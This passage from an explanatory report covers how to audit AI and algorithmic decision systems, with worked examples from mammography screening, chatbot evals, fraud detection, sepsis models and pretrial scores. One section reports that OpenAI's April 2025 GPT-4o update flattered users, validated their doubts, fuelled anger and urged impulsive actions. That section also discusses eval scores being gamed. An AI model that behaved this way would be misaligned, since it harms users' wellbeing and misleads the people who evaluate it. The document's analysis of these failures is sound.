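The quickest result is the number of cancers found at screening. A higher number is not always better, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Finding one of these is **overdiagnosis**, which raises the count but only exposes the patient to surgery or drugs she didn't need. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, take longer to count but are more informative, because they are often aggressive and a good program should have fewer of them. Overdiagnosis and deaths take even longer to measure.

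The best evidence so far comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four Swedish sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the standard method, or with AI. The software sent mammograms it scored as low-risk to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it highlighted suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result after two years of follow-up.

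| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers found | 420 | 355 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |

The researchers decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). A rise of more than 18% is therefore unlikely, so AI-supported reading met the criterion.

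ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) went further and announced that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%. The trial does not establish this. The same interval is compatible with a fall of 35% or a rise of 18%. By the rule of thumb used earlier for uncommon events, the gap would have to exceed 2 × √175, or about 26 cancers, before chance became an unlikely explanation, and it was 11. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 compared with 48) or of more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), which is encouraging but involves even smaller numbers.

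Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no loss of specificity. This increase is hard to interpret because sensitivity counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a success. The AI group had 65 more cancers, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Most of the extra cases are probably tumours that standard screening would have found later or that would otherwise never have been found. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 273 out of 355, or 77%, and remove about half of the improvement.

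That is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, and later screening rounds should help test it. If the software is finding dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer of them in the AI group in the next round. If the total stays higher in that group year after year, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation.

MASAI has therefore measured interval cancers but not deaths. It shows that the software is unlikely to make interval cancers much more common. The software also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so a screening service with too few radiologists could reasonably adopt it. To claim that the software saves lives, a service would need either figures for deaths or good evidence, from trials that measured both outcomes, that fewer interval cancers lead to fewer deaths. The results also come from a single country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

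England has started a larger trial called EDITH. It will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial will last three years and aims to find out whether AI can improve early detection, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If 350,000 women had their mammograms read with AI and 350,000 without, and the Swedish rates held, the AI group would have about 74 fewer interval cancers, just above the 68 that the rule of thumb requires. Even a trial this large might only barely confirm the 12% reduction that ecancer already reports as fact.

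AI can also choose who gets a further test, as in the ScreenTrustMRI trial, where it picked out women at high risk of cancer despite a clear mammogram. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI. The effect is far larger than MASAI's, but it is still an effect on how early doctors find cancer rather than on how long women live.

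### Testing changes to AI products

Software companies often use surrogates when they change a product. Before releasing a new version of a chatbot, a company may run an offline eval, in which people or another AI model score the chatbot's answers to a stored set of questions. The alternative is an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of real users and compares the results with the old version's. Offline evals are cheaper and faster, so companies want to know when they can rely on them alone.

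*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the medical theory to this question. Companies usually validate an eval by checking that its scores agree with human judgments of the same answers. This shows that the eval can distinguish good answers from bad ones, but the company needs to know whether a change that raises the score will also improve results for users. For example, a customer-service bot might learn to give complete, correct and very long replies. Human judges could prefer these replies and the eval could score them higher, while customers gave up reading and called the company instead.

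Each product change is treated like one clinical trial, with an effect on the eval and an effect on the outcome. The important question is whether the effect on the eval predicts the effect on the outcome across many similar changes. Schultzberg proves that this trial-level relationship is logically independent of the Prentice condition by constructing cases where each holds without the other.

In one example, a change raises the eval score by 1 or 2 points and raises or lowers the real outcome by 1, with all four combinations equally common. Within any single change, the whole effect on the outcome passes through the score, so the Prentice condition holds. But a higher score leads to better outcomes for some changes and worse ones for others, so a company learns nothing from a 2-point rise about whether users will benefit.

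In the other case, every change affects the score and the outcome by exactly the same amount, so the company could perfectly predict a change's effect on the outcome from its effect on the score. The Prentice condition still fails because each individual score is a noisy reading, so even among users with the same score, those who received the new version do better on average.

### Noise and biased judges

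A company's records can make a good eval look useless. Schultzberg gives an illustrative example in which the true squared correlation between the two kinds of effect is 0.6, meaning that effects on the eval explain 60% of the variation in effects on the outcome. The company sees only noisy estimates of both. The real effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, of the variation it sees is real. For the outcome, the real variance and the error are both 0.09, so only half is real. The squared correlation in the records will then be about

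0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The company can correct for this by subtracting the known measurement error from the variation it observes, but this assumes that errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the company scores the same conversations that it uses to measure the outcome, the errors may well be related, as they are when two effects are measured on the same patients. When Schultzberg simulated errors with a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate was 0.98 instead of 0.6, which would make the eval look almost perfect.

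Once the company has properly removed the noise, it can calculate its own surrogate threshold effect. In the same example, suppose it will accept at most a 10% risk of releasing a change that does no good. It could release any change that raised the eval by at least 2.94 percentage points and drop any that lowered it by at least 3.02. That would decide about one change in five, and the rest would still need an A/B test.

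A biased judge can also make a better version look worse. Suppose an AI judge passes 90% of good answers from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because it scores the new style lower, and fails 95% of bad answers from both. If the new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%, the measured pass rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point. Adding more questions makes the company more confident of the wrong conclusion. The company instead needs people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts on both versions.

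Schultzberg also tried the method on real experiments by Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected squared correlation was only 0.023. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise does not explain the low correlation. Under the rule, a change could skip an A/B test only if it raised the headline's rating by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every change had to be tested.

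A weak relationship between eval scores and clicks is not surprising, since the eval rewards clarity and vague headlines can attract clicks. The result demonstrates the method well, but it does not show that the eval was bad. If readers want headlines that make an article's contents clear, the eval may have reflected their interests better than clicks did.

### Why some live tests have to continue

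Once a company starts releasing high-scoring changes without A/B tests, it stops learning whether they work. If its engineers gradually find ways to raise the eval score without helping users, the high-scoring changes will get worse, but the remaining A/B tests may still look normal because they cover only changes with middling scores.

Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random share of the changes that would have skipped testing. He simulated a company whose eval stopped working for high-scoring changes. Without these audits, 31% of the changes it released on the eval alone failed to help users, against a promised limit of 10%. Watching the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. Testing 40% of the high-scoring changes revealed it in 96%, typically within three or four rounds of releases. These tests need not delay a release, because the company can run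 them during the release by withholding the new version from a small share of users.

If a benefits office shows that faster payments reduce rent arrears, it might then track only payment times. It would still need to measure arrears in a random sample from time to time, because staff could start meeting the payment target in ways that no longer help tenants.

### The GPT-4o update

Live tests protect users only if they measure something that matters to those users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

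OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The release process did not include an evaluation of sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

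OpenAI had also partly trained the model to produce those signals. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Schultzberg's rule would probably not have prevented this. It drops a change without a live test only when the eval predicts harm, and this update's offline evals looked good. At most, the rule would have required an A/B test, and the update had already done well in one. The update would also have passed random audits that recorded the same ratings. Neither the tests nor such audits would have measured whether people were better off for having talked to the model, and a rating given a few seconds after a pleasant answer is a poor surrogate for that.

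OpenAI restored the earlier version and promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would block a release over issues such as deception or personality problems even when A/B tests looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. These are improvements, particularly the commitment to act on warnings that nobody has yet quantified.

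OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people eventually tire of flattery, but it would help less with somebody who remains grateful for months to an assistant that encouraged them to stop taking their medicine. Neither this statement nor OpenAI's later one estimates how many people the update harmed. An auditor could get closer to an estimate by asking random samples of users of the old and new versions, some weeks later, whether they had acted on advice about a personal decision and how it had turned out.

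### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies have long ranked posts by how likely people are to click, reply or share. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this kind of ranking with what people said they wanted. They showed about 800 Twitter users both the posts the platform's algorithm had chosen for them and the most recent posts from accounts they followed, then asked them about each set.

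People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement was a reasonable guide to most of what they wanted to read. They did not prefer its political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, the posts were less angry and hostile, but may also have included more material that people already agreed with.

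People's stated preferences are still a surrogate for effects on their lives or on politics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. They spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, but the researchers found no significant change in the users' political polarisation. An auditor using uncivil posts as a surrogate for polarisation would have predicted a decrease that did not appear, at least within three months.

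## Obtaining outcome data when the system affects what is recorded

An auditor can use only recorded outcomes, and a deployed decision system affects those records. It influences whose outcomes people check, and it prompts them to intervene, which changes the outcomes of those they help. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system usually come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

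### Investigators find fraud only where they look

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications for emergency payments, and software flags 1,000 of them. Investigators examine every flagged application and none of the other 9,000, and they find that 200 are fraudulent.

| | Applications | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
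| Total | 10,000 | 200 to 9,200 | 800 to 9,800 |

The office has **selective labels**, meaning that it sees outcomes only for the cases its own decisions allowed it to see. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as a product. Let *F* be 1 if an application is truly fraudulent and 0 if it is honest, and let *Z* be 1 if somebody investigated it and 0 if nobody did. The office's records then contain

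*Y* = *Z* × *F*

An undetected fraud and an honest application both have *Y* = 0, so the records can't tell them apart. The true fraud rate is

P(*F* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1) + P(*F* = 1 | *Z* = 0) × P(*Z* = 0)

The office knows that it has found fraud in 2% of all applications (P(*Y* = 1)) and that it hasn't investigated 90% of them (P(*Z* = 0)). It doesn't know the fraud rate among the uninvestigated applications, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall fraud rate therefore lies between 2% and 92%, and the software could be catching anywhere from about a fiftieth of the fraud to all of it.

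Assumptions can narrow this range. If unflagged applications are no more likely to be fraudulent than flagged ones, at most 20% of them are, and the overall rate is between 2% and 20%. That assumption seems safe if the software is any good at identifying fraud, which is part of what the auditor wants to know. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops tighter bounds by using the recorded details of each case and assuming a limit on how much unrecorded information could matter. Unrecorded information matters most when people choose which cases to investigate. A caseworker who has spoken to two applicants may have good reason to investigate only one of them, even if their database records are identical.

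Selective labels also affect what the software learns next. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) argue in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* that an insurer that investigates only the claims with the highest predicted risk can end up with inconsistent estimates, which need not approach the truth however many claims it investigates. They propose adding some randomness to the choice of claims.

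### Random audit samples

The benefits office could draw a random audit sample of 300 from the 9,000 unflagged applications and investigate them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If it found nine frauds, the estimated fraud rate among unflagged applications would be 3%, with a plausible range of about 1.5% to 5.6%. The software would have missed about 270 frauds and caught 43% of the total, or between 28% and 60% after allowing for chance. That range is still wide, but much narrower than the 2% to 100% possible without the sample.

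The audit requires 300 extra investigations, 291 of them into people who did nothing wrong. The office could learn more from the same number of investigations by checking a larger share of the applications that were almost flagged, where fraud is probably more common. It would then need to record each application's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, recommends random samples for many fraud-detection systems in its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024). One reason is the feedback loop that forms when an insurer checks claims from one country more often, finds more fraud there and retrains its software on the results. Another is that inspectors may trust the computer too readily. If random cases are mixed with flagged ones and inspectors can't tell them apart, they have to examine each case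 on its merits. Random sampling also brings examples of new kinds of fraud into the data.

The authority gives an example of how a random sample could expose discrimination. People of one nationality make 95% of the claims that an insurer's algorithm flags, but account for only 15% of the fraud in a random sample. This is a good test if the sample is large enough. With nine frauds, 15% would be one or two people, so the benefits office would have to combine several years of samples before it could compare groups. DWP's random control group for Universal Credit advances has the same limitation.

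The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, does not set a standard sample size, and it warns that the burden on the people selected can outweigh the benefit. An office may not search someone's home just because it wants a random sample. Where a flag automatically blocks something, such as an online order, the authority suggests letting a random selection of high-risk cases through. An operator who wants to compare ethnic groups also needs a legal exception, because European data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin.

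### When a correct warning looks wrong

Auditors can use a random sample to find outcomes that nobody looked for, but not outcomes that somebody prevented, such as the admissions that nurses' visits averted at the clinic. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and uses software that warns staff when a patient is likely to collapse. Because of the warnings, staff treat 50 extra patients, which prevents 20 collapses.

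| Per 1,000 patients | Software hidden | Staff see alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the software picks out | 100 | 100 |
| Collapses among them | 40 | 20 |
| Collapses among other patients | 20 | 20 |
| Alerts followed by a collapse | 40% | 20% |
| Collapses that the software picked out | 67% | 50% |

The software ranks patients exactly as well in both columns, although it looks much less accurate in the second.

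Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how much a model's measured performance can drop when doctors act on its alerts. They took a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, then altered the outcomes in its data as if doctors had responded to its alerts. The model's area under the curve (AUROC) was originally 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. As the simulated doctors treated more of the flagged patients and the treatment became more effective, the unchanged model's apparent AUROC fell to 0.24.

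### Hiding the score from some staff

The most direct remedy is to hide the score from clinicians for randomly chosen patients and record those patients' outcomes. Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a tool, hiding it may put patients at risk or deprive them of their fair share of care.

Based on the figures in the table, hiding 100 alerts would let the hospital estimate the 40% figure to within about 10 percentage points, but it would also lead to about 20 collapses that the alerts could have prevented. Few ethics committees would accept that if they already knew the alerts worked so well. If the alerts don't work, hiding them harms nobody and may spare some patients unnecessary treatment. The objection is therefore much weaker before there is good evidence of benefit, so a hospital should do most of this testing before launch.

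For more than five months in 2024, Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, ran a sepsis warning tool that scored patients every 15 minutes and stored the results where clinicians couldn't see them (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Hiding scores may be harder for hospitals that already use a tool. They could hide only borderline scores, but they would then learn nothing about the patients at highest risk.

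The problem is milder for fraud systems. An office that lets some flagged payments through will lose money to fraudsters, but that is easier to justify than letting patients collapse.

### Correcting for treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose a way to estimate the missing figures without hiding anything. An auditor first estimates how much the treatment itself changes a patient's risk, after allowing for differences between treated and untreated patients. The system's effect on the outcome is then

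(treatment effect after launch × share treated after launch) − (treatment effect before launch × share treated before launch)

Say the treatment lowers the risk of collapse by 40 percentage points on average, and the hospital treated 50 patients in 1,000 before launch and 100 afterwards. The effect of the software is (−0.4 × 0.10) − (−0.4 × 0.05) = −0.02, or 20 fewer collapses per 1,000 patients. To correct the share of alerts that were right, the auditor divides this effect by the share of patients with an alert and subtracts the result from the observed figure:

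0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40

This is the 40% that the hospital would have seen with the software hidden. A similar correction recovers the 67%.

The researchers tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. In four scenarios, the software introduced a new treatment or changed the use of an existing one. In the most complicated one, a new test also increased use of that treatment. When the software raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected figure for the share of true cases caught was off by about 40% of its value, and the one for the share of alerts that were right was off by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the truth in all four scenarios.

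This is encouraging, but the simulated clinicians ignored information that only they could see, whereas real doctors treat patients who look ill in ways the records don't capture. This is the most worrying problem, because treated patients then do worse than their records would predict, which makes the treatment seem less effective than it is. No check on the data can rule out this bias. If the auditor estimated the treatment's effect at 20 points instead of 40, the corrected figure would be 30%, still well below the true figure.

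Ansari and colleagues reply that such errors nearly disappear when the number of treatments can't increase, for example when intensive care is always full. This is true only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is equally wrong before and after launch. That is doubtful when the software has changed who gets the beds. The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome, a single prediction per patient, and software that influences clinicians only through its alerts. Sepsis tools that produce a new score every few minutes don't meet these conditions.

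Developers could make the auditor's job easier by building models that predict what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such models, which would ideally use data from randomised trials. A hospital could then compare the predicted outcomes without treatment with the actual outcomes of untreated patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

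Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to audit because whether it is recorded depends partly on whether doctors suspect it. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The 2021 external validation at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 and showed that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

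Much of the gap may come from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. The lower figure has held up elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found 0.65.

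A hospital also needs to know whether alerts come before doctors recognize the problem themselves. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital for the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
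|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before doctors showed any suspicion as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered something before the patient formally met the definition, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Its predictions therefore partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to how little information exists early in a hospital stay, but an alert that arrives after the antibiotics is of little use whatever the reason.

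Epic responded that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Dutta and colleagues discuss one such study, which found 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis after the alerts began. They warn that staff looking for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases. For example, a hospital might record 100 sepsis patients one year, 20 of whom die. If the next year it records 100 similar patients, 20 of whom die, plus 50 mild cases who all survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though the number of deaths is the same.

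### The present version

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running it, although more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems, based on 227,091 hospital visits. For scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the health system.

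The new version can give doctors information they don't already have, but it still raises many false alarms. At a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the definition within an hour and before the blood test the model needs.

The alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it is. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order them could help a patient meet the definition. Alerts that help prevent sepsis have the opposite effect on measured accuracy, but an auditor can't assume that the two errors cancel out. Wong and colleagues point out that the number of sepsis cases stayed in line with earlier years, and that all four systems had already been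 using alerts from the first version. That is only partly reassuring, since the old alerts might have prompted the same orders. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

The silent test at Mass General Brigham is better evidence, because alerts that nobody saw can't have influenced a diagnosis. The AUROC there was 0.89 under the same broad definition of sepsis, well within the range Wong and colleagues found. The alerts therefore probably didn't inflate the live results by much, although the hospitals differ in other ways.

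Dutta and colleagues also say that the model did not get significantly worse when they counted only scores from before treatment. This is true for scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. The drop is hard to interpret because another measure of accuracy rose, but it deserves more attention than they give it in their conclusion.

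Even a silent test misses sepsis that nobody treated. To find it, a hospital could ask doctors to read the charts of a random sample of patients, including some who never received antibiotics, without seeing the scores. This takes a lot of doctors' time, and they may judge too confidently in hindsight or disagree with one another. They may also disagree with the official definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before that point at a balanced setting, so some warnings that counted as early might have come after the surveyed clinicians would have started antibiotics.

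### Linking records held elsewhere

Another organisation's records may already contain an independent outcome measure. A death register records deaths whether or not a doctor ordered antibiotics, and a court records evictions whether or not the benefits office flagged the tenant. Using these records avoids the problem of selective labels, but they don't show what treatment prevented, because they only include events that happened.

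The auditor has to work out which records belong to the same person. This is easy if both organisations use the same identity number. Otherwise the auditor must compare names, birth dates and addresses. A strict matching rule misses people who have moved or changed their names, while a loose one combines the records of different people.

Record matching often works less well for some groups than for others. Suppose 10% of refused applicants in each of two groups are evicted. The auditor can match 95% of the evicted applicants in one group to their court records, but only 75% in the other, whose names staff spell in several ways. The linked data will show eviction rates of 9.5% and 7.5%, so the second group will look less harmed because fewer of its records were matched. An auditor should check a sample by hand in each group, publish the match rates, and test whether the result holds under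 stricter and looser matching rules.

A person without a matching record may have been unharmed, or may have moved to another city. Some tenants leave before the landlord goes to court, so there is no court record of their move. A comparison of child-protection scores with hospital injuries would have the same problem if some families used a hospital that the data didn't cover. Auditors therefore need to know who was still living in the area, and for how long, before they treat a missing record as evidence that no harm occurred.

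Asking everyone for consent can introduce a further bias, because the people the office has harmed may trust it least and refuse. In the large sepsis studies, ethics boards waived consent because reading existing records posed minimal risk. A waiver is reasonable for existing records, but not for a new home visit or interview. Organisations can also reduce the privacy risk by sharing less. In the study of four health systems, each system analysed its own patients' data and shared only the results.

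### Who can demand the data

National audit offices usually have the strongest right to see public bodies' records. The UK's National Audit Office has a statutory right to the documents it reasonably needs from government departments, but it may not question the merits of a policy's objectives. It could investigate how many genuine applicants a department refused, but not whether the government should be trying to reduce fraud. A private vendor's files may be harder to obtain unless the contract provides for access.

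European data protection authorities can order an organisation to hand over personal data and explain how it uses that data. Because these powers exist to enforce data protection law, the authorities may have little reason to find out whether refused applicants later lost their homes.

Outside researchers have the most difficulty getting outcome data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but it doesn't cover hospitals or benefits offices. British law allows many public bodies to share de-identified data with accredited researchers but doesn't require them to. Much of the research on the Epic model comes from people who work at the hospitals that use it, and Epic shares the full details of how it developed the second version only with customers. These researchers know their data well, but someone outside the hospital would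 struggle to check their work.

A public body can avoid some of these difficulties by settling the terms of data access before it buys a system. The contract should require the vendor to keep every score, the version of the software that produced it, and a record of who saw it and when. The public body should keep the decision that followed and an identifier that can be used to link the records to outcome data later. If nobody logs whether a doctor saw an alert, even an auditor with full legal powers cannot tell which patients' treatment it could have changed.

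## Estimating what the system changed

An auditor who has outcome records can easily check whether a score predicts an omitted outcome, but this check reveals little about whether using the score improves that outcome. Suppose a housing office scores 1,000 tenants, and 40 of the 100 with the highest scores will lose their homes within a year unless somebody helps them. Using the score could save 20 homes or none, even though its accuracy is the same in each case. It saves 20 if the office responds by sending all 100 tenants a debt adviser and advice prevents half of the evictions. It saves none if the office has no advisers, or if caseworkers were already sending advisers to the same 100 tenants before the software arrived.

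Roughly speaking,

effect on the outcome = share of cases in which the decision changes × average effect of those changes

and an accuracy figure measures neither part.

The auditor needs to compare how the same cases turn out with and without the system. For each tenant *i*, let *W*ᵢ(1) be 1 if the tenant loses their home when staff can see the score and 0 if not, and let *W*ᵢ(0) be the corresponding value when staff can't see it. The system's effect is the average of *W*ᵢ(1) − *W*ᵢ(0). Nobody can observe both values for one tenant, so every study design has to estimate the missing values from other tenants.

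"With the system" should mean that staff could see the score, whether or not they followed it. Staff may follow the score mainly in easy cases, so an auditor who looked only at cases where they followed it could confuse the system's effect with the easiness of the cases. "Without the system" should mean whatever the organisation would really do instead, which Liu and colleagues call the bureaucratic counterfactual. This is usually a manual priority list or staff judgment, and rarely nothing.

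### Randomised access

The strongest design randomises which cases come with a score. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new crime if released. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that court staff gave the judge the PSA only when the case number was even. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. Four counties in Utah have hosted a similar trial, described in *Triage Score* (2026), and other researchers have run randomised trials of child-protection scores.

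This design assumes that the two groups were alike to begin with, which an auditor can check by comparing their ages, charges and criminal records. It also assumes that showing a score in one case doesn't affect decisions in later cases, which is harder to check. A judge who sees scores half the time may learn what raises or lowers them and apply the same reasoning to everyone, which would make the system's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how such exposure could bias a trial's estimate. It would be a warning sign if decisions in the group without scores drifted towards what the scores would have recommended. Randomising whole courts or offices avoids most of this problem, but it takes many more cases.

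### A cutoff in the score

Many organisations treat people differently on either side of a cutoff. If the housing office sends an adviser to every tenant who scores 70 or more, tenants who score 69 and 70 are nearly identical, but only those who score 70 get help. A sudden drop in evictions at 70 is therefore probably due to the adviser. To measure the drop with a **regression discontinuity** design, the auditor fits one line to the outcomes just below the cutoff and another to those just above it, then measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

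The design assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that nobody can push a case across it. If caseworkers have been adjusting answers to get people help, an unusual number of tenants will score exactly 70. The estimate is also doubtful if tenants on either side of the cutoff differ in age or income, or if it changes a lot when the auditor includes a wider range of scores. Even when the design works, it only shows the effect on people near the cutoff, who may gain less from help than those at the top of the list.

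Kentucky's pretrial score shows how comparing people on either side of a cutoff can mislead. The score runs from 0 to 24, and 14 or more counts as high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. From June 2011, the state recommended that judges not demand money bail from anyone scoring below 14. But Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that other relevant factors also changed at 14, so comparing people who scored 13 with people who scored 14 would have attributed the effects of those factors to the recommendation. The factors had also changed at 14 before June 2011, so Albright measured the gap between the two sides in both periods and subtracted the earlier gap from the later one.

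### Staggered rollout

Organisations often introduce a system in some offices before others. Suppose evictions fall from 50 to 40 per 1,000 tenants in the offices that start early, and from 52 to 47 in the offices still waiting. A **difference-in-differences** estimate subtracts one change from the other:

(40 − 50) − (47 − 52) = −5

The assumption is that without the system, both sets of offices would have changed by the same amount. That assumption is doubtful if their eviction rates were already moving apart before the launch, or if the early offices volunteered because they had a problem. When there are several waves, the auditor should compare each new office only with those still waiting, since offices that started earlier may still be changing because of the system.

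A technical limitation created a comparison of this kind in a large county in the western United States, where child-protection workers could see a risk score in their morning meetings but not in their afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, examined about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. With the score available, workers opened fewer cases on low-risk referrals, but the effect was small and faded over time. They treated high-risk referrals much as they did without it. The analysis mainly covers workers' decisions, so a separate measure would be needed to determine whether children were any safer.

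### Before-and-after series

The weakest design compares an outcome before and after launch in one place. It assumes the earlier trend would have continued, so the auditor needs enough earlier data to see a trend. If the outcome changes just as much in similar places that don't have the system, something else is probably responsible. That happened in Chicago, where homicides fell across the whole city after it switched off its gunshot sensors.

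Jurisdictions also tend to adopt scores alongside other reforms. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in 2014 together with related policy changes. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the county then released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. This is a good result for the reforms as a package, but it is unclear how much of it is due to the PSA, especially since the county had previously used a different risk assessment.

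### How many cases an audit needs

Serious outcomes are often rare, and audits of rare outcomes need a surprising number of cases. Suppose 2% of tenants lose their homes without the system and 1.6% do with it, which would be a valuable reduction of one fifth. The number of cases needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

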